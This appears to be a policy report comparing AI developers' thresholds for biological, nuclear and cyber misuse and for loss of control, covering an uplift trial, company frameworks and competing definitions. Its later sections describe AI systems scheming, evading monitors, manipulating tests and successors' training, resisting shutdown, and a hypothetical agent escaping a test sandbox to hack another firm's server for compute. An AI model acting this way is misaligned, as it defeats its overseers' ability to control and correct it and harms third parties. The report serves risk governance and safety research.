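The FMF's brief is mostly about combining AI agents with biological tools, which are AI systems built for biological work. Some are trained on genetic data and can predict the effects of a genetic change or help a scientist design something new. Using them well normally takes knowledge of both biology and computing, because the user must pick the right tool, prepare the data and interpret technical results. An agent could do much of this for a beginner. The FMF cites a RAND Corporation evaluation from June 2026 in which agents could already handle the first steps of choosing and operating several tools. Agents might also rebuild a restricted tool from published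 papers and open-source software.

This makes the line between novices and experts less clear. The FMF expects that some non-experts could use agents to assemble or adapt biological tools, including tools for modifying organisms. Microsoft's and OpenAI's thresholds cover models that help novices with known threats or experts with new ones, but neither company has a threshold written for models that help novices create new threats. Such a model would presumably still cross their lower thresholds, but those might trigger weaker safeguards than the danger called for.

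### Measuring uplift

Companies have several ways to test whether a model has crossed a biological threshold. Benchmarks show what the model knows, and representative laboratory tasks show what it can do alone. In red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and judge how useful that help is. An uplift study compares people who have the model with similar people who don't. Only this kind of study measures all three parts of a threshold together, because the researchers choose the people, set the task and measure the difference.

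The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) suggests testing whether a model can help an attacker overcome each of the main obstacles, from forming an idea and acquiring materials to releasing a weapon. It also suggests testing whether the model can do biological research by itself. No single result is likely to be conclusive, and the FMF says it is still unclear which combination of results would be.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes three tiers of disclosure, because a detailed public account of how AI could help make a weapon might help someone make one. Outsiders may therefore not see all the evidence.

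### A trial in a real laboratory

The largest public trial of uplift in hands-on biology ran between June and August 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) paid 153 people with very little laboratory experience to work in a real laboratory in Massachusetts. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Another 76 were assigned to a group that could use the internet but had AI tools blocked. Both groups were given the same five tasks, which together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a harmless virus common in gene therapy instead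 of a dangerous one. They told participants what to achieve but not how to do it or which materials to use. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant across all participants. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. Among people who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference.

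Other results also suggested that AI helped modestly. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more of the AI group than the comparison group reached the step. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% range from 0.74 (AI makes success less likely) to 2.62.

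Models of that period already beat experts on some biology benchmarks, so many people expected a larger effect. The effect was smaller partly because beginners often cannot tell when a model is wrong. The models frequently gave incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials for one task. Laboratory work also involves skills that are hard to learn from text, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it did.

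The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect on the main result. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks were much harder than expected. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing the core tasks, the success rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 12%. A trial of this size would have detected that increase only about 36% of the time.

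The trial's task was also easier than a real attempt, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and participants did not have to join the separate steps into one project. But participants had only 156 hours, less than a tenth of the working year that Anthropic's old threshold allowed an attacker. The FMF helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, although the funders had no authority over the design. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst case, since both the models and people's skill at using them were improving. The trial cannot show how much the models of late 2026 would help a beginner, and it did not test experts.

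### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic now has two thresholds that cover only chemical and biological weapons, a lower one called CB-1 and a higher one called CB-2. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then deploy, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (a report released with a new model), Anthropic wrote that it was difficult to be fully confident whether a model had crossed this threshold. It treated Mythos 5.1, like earlier models, as if it had crossed CB-1, and applied the corresponding safeguards.

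This is a precaution, so the trial does not contradict it. Nobody has publicly demonstrated that a beginner with a current model can make a biological weapon. But if Anthropic wrongly assumes that a model is dangerous, it will block some biologists' harmless questions, whereas many people could die if it wrongly assumes that the model is safe. A company can therefore reasonably act on much weaker evidence than a scientist would need to publish a positive finding.

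CB-2 is about a well-funded team trying to develop a new weapon. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace, throughout design and deployment, one of the few world-leading specialists such a team would normally have to recruit. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could not. Anthropic had outside experts score the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant insights comparable to a world leader's. The biologists' median score was 2, and nobody gave a 4. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. According to Anthropic, the model had few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, and made mistakes that only someone with considerable expertise would catch.

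Another of Anthropic's tests suggested the opposite. Five biologists with doctorates, each working with a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' plans from the general microbiologists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agreed that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise in this scenario. This resembles the substitution CB-2 describes, but the task was defensive, the teams only had to produce a plan, and the specialists were not necessarily world leaders in their field.

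MCNAIR, which reviewed the decision using public evidence, found that it depended mostly on such exercises with human participants. These exercises are closer to the real question than a multiple-choice benchmark, but they are slow to run and involve few people, and their results depend on the graders' opinions.

Whether a model crosses a threshold depends on the threshold's wording as well as on the tests. The older CBRN-4 threshold covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. CB-2 similarly used to cover help for moderately resourced teams with experts, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. In 2026 Anthropic changed the CB-2 test to whether a model could replace a world-leading specialist, and called the change a clarification. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an "updated threshold" for new weapons among the changes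 to its policy.

Soon after the change, Anthropic assessed Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1. It concluded that the model did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under the older wording, it would have been hard to say this and still place the model below the threshold. The new definition is more specific, and Anthropic may have had good reasons to prefer it, but it also raised the amount of help a model must give to cross the threshold.

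In November 2026 Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of another timed exercise. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports without the model, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews each new system card, agreed that the model had not crossed CB-2, but wanted Anthropic to say what score would have counted as crossing it. Without a score fixed beforehand, Anthropic can always conclude that a new model is only somewhat better than the last one it cleared. Mowshowitz also doubted that the tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

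### Nuclear security

Nuclear weapons are harder to fit into a threshold because lack of knowledge is not what stops most attackers. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), explains that the main obstacle is obtaining high-quality nuclear material, which governments and plant operators guard with many layers of physical and digital security. The FMF and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) held a series of workshops on the subject in 2025.

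The workshop experts named two outcomes as the most severe: theft of enough material for a possible nuclear device, and severe harm to people and the environment from sabotage of a nuclear facility. They excluded weapons design because so much of it is classified.

The FMF thinks AI could accelerate these existing threats. A model might piece together scattered public information about a plant's layout and suppliers, help plan an attack, or write convincing messages to deceive the staff. These abilities would be just as useful against a dam or a hospital, so developers cannot easily test for nuclear knowledge alone. Developers also cannot judge how much help would be too much without knowing how plants protect themselves, and much of that is secret. The VCDNP concluded that reducing these risks would fall disproportionately on the nuclear security community.

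### Cyberattacks

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports an emerging consensus on two thresholds. A model crosses the first if it significantly helps people with limited cybersecurity expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second if it can carry out a complete attack by itself. Many of the members' definitions mention vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can use to break into a system. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not had time to fix.

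The next table gives the members' thresholds as the FMF reported them for January 2026. It omits Microsoft's two lowest levels.

| Company and level | Who gets help | How much | To do what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A moderately skilled person, such as one with undergraduate-level knowledge | "Material uplift" beyond public research and tools | Discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation |
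| Anthropic | Not stated | "Significantly enhance or automate" | Carry out sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Not stated | "Sufficient uplift" to add expected harm on a severe scale | Carry out high-impact attacks |
| Meta | Not stated | Full automation for two of the three outcomes | Break into a well-protected corporate network; exploit critical zero-days before defenders can fix them; or cause widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud |
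| Microsoft, high | People with low to medium skill | "Meaningful uplift" | Carry out highly disruptive or destructive attacks |
| Microsoft, critical | People with little skill, or well-resourced experts | "Meaningful uplift" for the unskilled, "enables" for experts | Exploit major vulnerabilities, or attack well-protected targets in new ways |
| OpenAI, high | Not stated | Removes obstacles to operating at a larger scale | Automate complete attacks on reasonably protected targets, or automate the discovery and use of vulnerabilities |
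| OpenAI, critical | Nobody, or someone who supplies only a general goal | No human intervention | Find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected critical systems, or attack such targets in new ways |

The consensus on non-experts looks weaker here than in biology. Only Amazon and Microsoft specify how skilled the attacker is, and Amazon describes one who has already studied the subject. The other four companies describe only the attack. Agreement on automation is clearer, since Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all mention it.

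The difference from biology makes sense because a model can tell a beginner how to grow cells, but a person still has to handle them, whereas a model with the right tools can both write an attack program and run it. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* similarly argues that cyber threats are becoming real sooner than others because models train heavily on code and can act directly on networks. CSIS also cites a May 2026 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete alone was doubling every few months.

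In a capture-the-flag exercise, an agent tries to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. A cyber range simulates a whole network. Both show what an agent can do alone, but the evaluators usually give it a clear objective, and there may be nobody defending the simulated network. To measure how much the model helps a person, a company needs a controlled trial like the one in biology.

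Even the targets are poorly defined. Several companies refer to "hardened" systems or ones that follow security "best practices", and the FMF acknowledges limited agreement on what those practices are. If OpenAI and Meta test the same model on networks with different defences, one might find that the model has crossed its threshold while the other finds that it has not.

### Changes since January 2026

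Part of the cyber table was out of date within two weeks. The FMF published it on 13 February, with an entry for Anthropic taken from the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy with version 3.0 on 24 February. By September, Anthropic was assessing models under the policy for chemical and biological weapons and for autonomy, and reporting its cyber results separately. Meta has also replaced the framework that the FMF quoted, though the new one still covers large-scale scams.

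OpenAI's thresholds have stayed the same, but by the company's own judgement Astra has since reached the critical level.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's (FMF) *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* set out a way to score jailbreaks on how much ability they unlock, how wide a range of abilities they unlock, how easy they are to use, and how easy they are to discover. The framework is the FMF's first attempt at a common scale for something close to severity in the cyber domain, but it ranks failures of safeguards and does not set the point at which a model becomes dangerous. The FMF is still testing whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar scores, and it is taking public comments until 21 December.

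### What "significant" means

Most of these thresholds depend on a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Frontier Model Forum has not defined any of these words. In May 2025 it said that developers had to use their own judgement about biological uplift, and that a shared definition might be useful. Nine months later it said the same about cyber uplift, in almost identical words.

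The biology trial shows why a definition would matter. The models did not measurably increase the share of people who finished the core tasks. They made success about 1.4 times as likely in the pooled estimate, and they helped people succeed at growing cells about six days sooner. A company could call the result insignificant by the first measure or significant by the third without contradicting the FMF's definition.

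A fixed threshold for how much a model increases someone's chance of success would have its own problems. Doubling the chance from one in a million to two in a million hardly matters, while raising it from 30% to 45% matters a great deal, even though that is only 1.5 times as high. A useful definition would have to account for the starting chance, the size of the possible harm, and perhaps the number of people who might try.

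### Skilled attackers and crowds of beginners

The cyber thresholds barely cover the most capable attackers. These include advanced persistent threats, which are skilled, well-funded groups, often backed by a government, that break into a network and stay there. The Frontier Model Forum notes that frameworks generally do not discuss how such groups might use AI. Microsoft's critical level is a partial exception.

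One argument for concentrating on beginners is that skilled groups can already do a lot of damage, so a model may add less to their abilities. The FMF also suggests that skilled groups may pay more attention to international norms. But slightly improving a powerful group's abilities could do more harm than greatly improving an incompetent group's. The FMF's examples of catastrophic cyberattacks include NotPetya, which spread around the world in 2017 and which the US and UK governments blamed on the Russian military. Meserole testified that groups linked to four states have already used advanced agents.

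Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have thresholds for experts or state programmes in biology, but state hackers are mostly not covered by the thresholds for cyberattacks. It is hard to see why the two should be treated differently.

The FMF also has no rule for adding up small amounts of help to many people. Suppose that 10,000 amateurs each have a 0.1% chance of carrying out a disruptive cyberattack in a given year, which makes ten attacks a year on average. If a new model raises each person's chance to 0.3%, the average rises to 30. A trial with 153 of these amateurs would probably produce no successes in either group, and the company might conclude that the model gave no significant uplift.

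Suppose that the model also raises one skilled group's chance from 30% to 60%. This adds an average of only 0.3 attacks a year, compared with 20 from the amateurs, but a threshold based on individual uplift would be much more likely to catch it because the effect on that one group looks far larger. Which is worse depends on how much damage each attack does. The Frontier Model Forum calls the distinction between these two cases an open question, and recognises that a large population of novice attackers could shift the balance against defenders. In the related problem of risk creep, the small increases come from a series of models rather than from a single model with many users.

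A model that finds vulnerabilities can also help defenders fix them. The amateurs' attacks might rise by less than the example suggests, or even fall, if the water company gets the model first and has the staff to use it. The FMF says companies must weigh these benefits but gives no method for subtracting them from the harm.

Fraud is the clearest case of harm that adds up from many small events, none of which would be catastrophic alone. Meta is the only FMF member in the cyber table with a fraud threshold, which covers widespread economic damage from "scaled long form fraud and scams". Because this threshold applies to the total damage, it is closer than the others to the cumulative measure that the FMF lacks.

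### Attacks without an attacker

The threshold for autonomous attacks leaves out most of the three-part definition, because a model that can carry out an attack from start to finish may not be helping a person do it. At OpenAI's critical level, a person might supply only a general goal, and the model would do the rest.

The same ability could therefore lead to misuse, if a gang orders the attack on the water company, or to loss of control, if an agent attacks unasked and nobody can stop it. In a capture-the-flag exercise or a cyber range, the evaluators tell the agent what to attack, so a high score shows that it could carry out the attack but not whether it would start one on its own.

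The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has begun to mix misuse and loss of control in its publications. It listed non-experts, experts and "Agentic systems/Loss of control" as potential misusers of biological tools. The last entry refers to agents that carry out more of the work with little human involvement, which could make harmful activity harder to notice or interrupt. OpenAI's critical threshold for biology similarly covers a model that can produce a threat without human intervention. In cybersecurity, CSIS links recent autonomous attacks to companies' failures to address misalignment.

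The distinction matters most to developers when they choose safeguards. The FMF's cyber report includes fully automated attacks among the dangers that misuse safeguards should prevent, and it defines technical safeguards as measures that stop users from getting harmful help. Such a measure could block the gang's request, but it might not stop the agent that broke in on its own, because there was no user request to block.

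## How loss of control is defined inside and outside industry

A company can assess misuse by asking what a model would let somebody do. Loss of control also depends on what the model does without being asked and whether people can still stop it. These two factors are hard to turn into a threshold, and companies, researchers and lawmakers define loss of control very differently.

### The Frontier Model Forum's wording

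The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has used three terms related to loss of control. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* lists one of them, "model autonomy", among the capabilities of concern that FMF members agreed in March 2025 to tell each other about. Autonomy is the ability to carry out long tasks without help. An agent that plans and books a two-week holiday is fairly autonomous without being a threat to public safety.

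In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum named its risk domain "advanced autonomous behavior threats", a term that concerns what a system does with its autonomy.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) wrote its information-sharing brief after the agreement's first year. The brief describes risks ranging from biological and cyber misuse to "more systemic concerns around autonomous action and loss of control", but doesn't define either of the last two. It also advises governments to base any incident-reporting requirement on concrete thresholds or kinds of harm, because companies will interpret vague definitions differently. The FMF has not yet published such a threshold for loss of control.

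In September 2026, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) still described its main focus as significant risks "including" CBRN and advanced cyber threats. The word "including" leaves room for other risks, but someone who read only that description would not learn that the FMF has a domain for autonomous behaviour.

### Three dangers in one domain

The FMF's domain combines unintended aims, self-improvement and automated AI research, which can each occur without the others.

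A system can have unintended aims without any skill at AI research. The agent that broke into the water company's controls to get more computing power is an example.

Self-improvement means that a system makes itself or its successor more capable. The danger is that people have tested only the earlier version. Their results, and the safeguards they chose based on them, may not apply to the new one.

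Automated AI research can be dangerous even if every system follows instructions. Suppose a developer produces a new model every six months and needs two months to test each one for biological risks. It then hands its research over to thousands of obedient agents, which produce a new model every month. The testers fall further behind with each model, even though staff could switch off any of the agents at any time. The FMF worries about such acceleration because it leaves less time to deal with every other risk.

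It makes sense to group the three because a misaligned model that does AI research has unusual opportunities to cause harm. Anthropic warns that systems used inside AI companies could manipulate how their successors are trained and the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. However, a threshold for research ability can miss a model that is a mediocre researcher but good at hiding what it does.

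Anthropic found that its threshold for automated research was a poor trigger for checking misalignment. Under its old policy, it had to make a detailed case about misalignment only once a model crossed that threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Two weeks later, it replaced the policy with one that has a separate threshold for misalignment.

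Google moved partly in the opposite direction that April, when it merged misalignment and AI research into one domain but kept separate thresholds for them. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a GovAI staff member, suggests that Google merged them because the two risks have similar threat models and need similar mitigations.

### What the six companies' frameworks cover

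| Company and framework | How it covers autonomous behaviour |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | One threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings and another for automated research |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | One level for stealth and situational awareness, and two higher levels for AI research |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Thresholds for AI self-improvement, but none for misalignment itself |
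| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Three tiers for loss of control, which are exploratory except where they concern self-improvement |
| Meta, second framework | Loss of control, which Meta looks for in failures of existing controls |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | "Advanced autonomy", the ability to do expert-level work, including AI research, without human help; no threshold for misalignment itself |
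| Amazon, February 2025 | Automated AI research only |

Anthropic's misalignment threshold depends on how a model is used as well as what it can do. A model crosses the threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has at least a moderate capacity to pursue goals and deceive people. It must also plausibly be able to carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the chance of a later global catastrophe. The same model might therefore be above the threshold when it writes training code for its successor and below it when it answers customers' questions. A model that could do no more than cut off one city's water for three days would not cross the threshold.

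Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a level that a model reaches if it has enough situational awareness and stealth that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Situational awareness is the ability to discover and use facts about where the model is running, and stealth is the ability to get round basic oversight. The GovAI staff member calls this definition "notably vague", because it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached the level. The wording is cautious, though, since doubt is enough to trigger a risk assessment.

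Google took about two years to set explicit criteria for how much misalignment risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind (2025) acknowledged that the first version of its framework focused mainly on misuse. In February 2025 it added deceptive alignment, which it described as the risk of an autonomous system deliberately undermining human control. In September 2025 it still called its misalignment levels exploratory and gave no explicit criteria for acceptable risk. The April 2026 version has such criteria.

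OpenAI splits its coverage of loss of control between two documents. The detailed tiers are in the Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to comply with the law. But when OpenAI (2026) announced that document, it said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, and the only loss-of-control risk on that framework's main list is self-improvement. Misalignment can still affect decisions under the Preparedness Framework. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, a model with high cyber ability probably also needs safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses it widely inside the company.

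The thresholds for automated research also differ. Anthropic's is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling the speed has a larger effect than it may seem. Suppose that computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year. Together they give a ninefold improvement:

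3 × 3 = 9

At double the speed, two years of progress fit into one, so the improvement is

9 × 9 = 81

OpenAI's critical level requires a greater acceleration than Anthropic's test. One way to reach it is for a new generation of models to arrive in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace lasting several months. Google's lower research level requires progress to be "substantially accelerating from historical rates", but Google gives no figure. A threefold speedup in research would meet Anthropic's test for speed but not OpenAI's, and Google would have to decide whether it counted as "substantially accelerating".

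### Definitions from outside industry

Researchers disagree about whether loss of control must be permanent. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, note that some use the term for a permanent, irrecoverable loss of human oversight, and others for temporary departures from intended behaviour. They cite the International AI Safety Report 2026, by Yoshua Bengio and other researchers, as an example of the stricter use.

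The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, is at the other extreme. According to the summary in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the bill would define loss of control as a system behaving contrary to human instruction, operating beyond its intended scope or pursuing goals its designers did not intend. Read literally, this is broad enough to include a chatbot that replies in French after its user has asked for English.

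The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, has its own definition. Loss of control is a state in which an AI system departs so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the unwanted results. IST regards this state as hypothetical, so it borrows a method from intelligence agencies to track how close the world is to it. It looks for seven warning signs:

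- scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal while appearing to behave;
- manipulation of vulnerable users or human operators;
- deception;
- attempts to avoid shutdown or correction;
- unauthorised acquisition of resources;
- competent pursuit of the wrong goal in a new situation;
- gradual drift away from the behaviour its developer trained.

Warning levels run from 0, when nobody has observed any of these signs, to 5, when control mechanisms have broken down and corrective measures do not work. At level 1 the signs appear only in research or controlled tests. At level 2 there are isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same sign. Level 3 requires a consistent pattern across different uses. The conditions for level 4 include widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm. Only level 5 closely matches IST's definition of loss of control.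 But IST reports that all seven signs have already appeared in experiments, research or deployed systems.

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) treats loss of control as a spectrum. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception and related behaviour, reviewed 130 works and drew 12 concrete scenarios from them. It compared the scenarios by severity (how many people they harm, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm once it has begun), and arrived at three grades:

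- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience, but too little to count as a national-level event by the economic standard that US agencies use.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult to contain, though not impossible.
- **Strict loss of control** ends in human extinction.

These grades leave a gap between bounded and strict loss of control. If an AI system permanently took over a country's government and the population survived, the event would not be bounded, because nobody could contain it, but it would not be strict either. Apollo calls its taxonomy approximate, and the gap matters little for the smaller incidents that companies are likely to face first.

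Carlucci and colleagues add a time limit to the definition. They studied AI coding agents inside an AI company and define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. By this definition, a working off switch is not enough if staff would learn of the problem too late to prevent that harm. Control can also erode without a dramatic failure, for example if reviewers gradually come to trust the agents' code and stop reading it closely.

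The laws in force use the idea of loss of control without fully defining it. California's SB 53 includes a model evading the control of its developer or user, but only as one way of causing harm above the law's severity thresholds. The EU's code of practice concerns whether people can direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy both. Its combined definition includes the inability to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model", evasion of a developer's or user's controls, and autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. An agent that stole money on its own would therefore count even if its operators could have stopped it at any time. Carlucci and colleagues conclude that neither SB 53 nor the EU code has a definition complete enough for regulators to apply consistently.

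### One escape, many answers

Suppose a developer is testing an agent on a simulated water company. The agent finds a flaw in the barrier around the simulation, gets onto the internet and breaks into another firm's server to use its computing power. Staff notice after nine hours and shut the agent down on the first attempt. Nobody is hurt, and the other firm spends $300,000 on repairs.

| Definition | Is this loss of control? | Reason |
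|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | No | People regained control |
| Apollo Research | Yes, at the lowest grade (deviation) | The harm was small and easy to stop |
| Institute for Security and Technology | No, but it is a warning sign | The operators could still stop the agent |
| Carlucci and colleagues | Probably not | Staff acted before there was serious harm |
| US Senate bill | Yes | The agent operated beyond its intended scope |
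| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Yes in kind, but not in severity | The agent evaded its developer's controls, but the harm was far below the framework's figures |
| California's SB 53 | Not catastrophic harm | Evading control is on the law's list, but the harm was too small |
| Frontier Model Forum | No definition to apply | The behaviour fits the domain, but the harm was not extreme |

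Small details could change some of these answers. If the agent had reached a real pumping station and cut off the water within two hours, a nine-hour response would have been too slow, and the event would probably have met Carlucci and colleagues' definition. On IST's scale, the escape looks like an isolated incident at level 2. But the repair bill is measurable harm, so it would be at level 4 if meeting one of that level's conditions is enough.

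SB 53 defines a risk rather than an event, so the escape could still matter as evidence that the model might do something much worse. The law also separately requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get round their controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Whether the developer had to report the escape could therefore depend on how the agent got out and what the test was for.

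Anthropic's and Google's thresholds describe models rather than incidents. An agent that gets through a barrier unnoticed has shown some of the stealth in Google's definition, so the escape would be a reason to reassess the model. It would be weaker evidence under Anthropic's threshold, because a break-in at an unrelated firm does not show that the agent could raise the odds of a global catastrophe.

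Developers can disclose an event to each other or the public even if it meets no definition of loss of control. The Frontier Model Forum recommends voluntary information sharing for near-misses and incidents too minor for formal reporting. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026 with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour, sets up a separate voluntary scheme for publishing such cases.

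The broadest and narrowest definitions do little to help a company decide when to act. Under the Senate bill's broad definition, a company would have to treat almost every software fault as a loss of control. The narrowest definition counts only permanent losses, so a company that waited for one would be too late to respond. Apollo's grades let a company record the escape as a real but minor failure, and Carlucci and colleagues' time limit lets it ask how much worse the next escape could be before anyone noticed.

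### Abilities and tendencies

A capability threshold suits misuse because the attacker supplies the intention. If a model with millions of users can help a beginner make a weapon, its developer can reasonably assume that somebody will ask it to. The model's tendency to refuse matters, but attackers can get around refusals with a jailbreak or by stealing the model.

A misaligned model can cause harm without anyone asking it to. Two models may be equally good at breaking into computers, but one stays within its permissions while the other breaks in whenever it runs short of computing power. Both would get the same score on a test of hacking ability. To tell them apart, the developer needs to know their tendencies, which researchers call propensities.

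Google's framework reflects this difference. To decide whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, Google DeepMind considers how well its safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, what rival models can do and how often people have attempted similar misuse. For misalignment, it also considers the model's propensities and can accept the risk if the model is very unlikely to have harmful ones.

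Google does not cite rival models as grounds for accepting the risk of misaligned behaviour. This makes sense because a rival's misaligned agent does not make a company's own any less dangerous. The moving baselines that companies use for misuse therefore have no obvious equivalent for misalignment.

The timing of risk assessments differs too. Google has to assess the remaining risk of misuse only before an external release, since it considers its ordinary controls on staff sufficient. It also has to assess the risk of misalignment before high-risk internal uses, because an agent with access to the company's systems could do harm before any customer uses it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) goes further and calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning.

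OpenAI defines its tiers for loss of control mostly by what a model can do. A model at the middle tier does the work of a human expert and can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring. One example is a model that can find and exploit gaps in monitoring "if incentivized to do so". The tier does not depend on how often the model would do this on its own. In August 2026, however, OpenAI said it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

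One reason to rely on ability is that tendencies are very hard to measure. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and the model never breaks the rules. By a standard statistical rule, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about

3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.3%

If customers give the model ten million tasks, a rate just under 0.3% would mean almost 30,000 violations. To show that the rate was below one in a million, the developer would need about three million tests without a violation.

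Even that calculation assumes the model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. Anthropic warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. Carlucci and colleagues consider tests of propensity too immature to support numerical estimates of the risk. They add that there is no established way to break a loss of control into measurable steps, and no past catastrophes from which to estimate a rate.

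A model's abilities are therefore still useful as a first filter. If a model cannot hide sabotage from a basic monitor, its developer can argue that the model is safe without knowing how it tends to behave. Anthropic expects early safety arguments to rely heavily on such limits in ability. The argument gets weaker as models improve, and once a model can evade the monitor, the developer needs evidence about its tendencies.

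Apollo Research argues that methods based on capabilities are not yet mature enough for systematic governance. It recommends focusing on what people can control directly: where they use a system, which tools they give it and what they permit it to do. An agent with no connection to the pump controls cannot stop the pumps, whatever its tendencies, unless it finds a way to connect itself.

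## How attention is divided between misuse and loss of control

AI companies find misuse easier to measure than loss of control, and they have jointly published far more about misuse. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) lists its output publicly, so a rough count is possible.

### What the FMF publishes and pays for

In September 2026 the Frontier Model Forum listed 18 issue briefs. The table sorts them by title.

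| Subject | Briefs |
|---|---|
| Biology | 5 |
| Cyber, alone or with CBRN | 2 |
| Security of models and agents | 3 |
| Monitoring a model's written reasoning | 1 |
| General methods, such as thresholds and red-teaming | 7 |

Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text a model produces as it works through a problem. Staff can read it for signs that an agent is about to do something its developer did not intend. The brief on chain of thought is the only one whose title points mainly towards loss of control, though the general briefs may cover it too.

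The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) organises its work similarly, with workstreams in April 2026 on biology, cyber, nuclear, security and frontier AI frameworks. Its 2025 list was the same except that it had no nuclear workstream. Autonomous behaviour still has no workstream of its own, although it is one of the FMF's three risk domains and nuclear weapons are only part of another.

The AI Safety Fund divides its grants more evenly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the 11 projects in the second round. Three are about cybersecurity. Two are about biology, and two more probably are, judging by the organisations that received the grants. Another three are about supervising AI agents. Apollo Research is building monitors to detect scheming, and the other two projects study how to oversee or discipline groups of agents. FAR.AI's project on the "safety-adversary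 gap" is hard to classify from its title.

The FMF published the total for the round but not the amount of each grant. At the average of about $470,000 per grant, the three projects on supervising agents would have received about $1.4 million of the $5.2 million. Besides the Virology Capabilities Test, the fund had earlier paid for work on bacterial threats, according to the FMF's *Latest from the FMF*. The fund has reserved its remaining money for narrow projects on "urgent bottlenecks", according to the FMF's *AI Safety Fund*, which does not name a subject.

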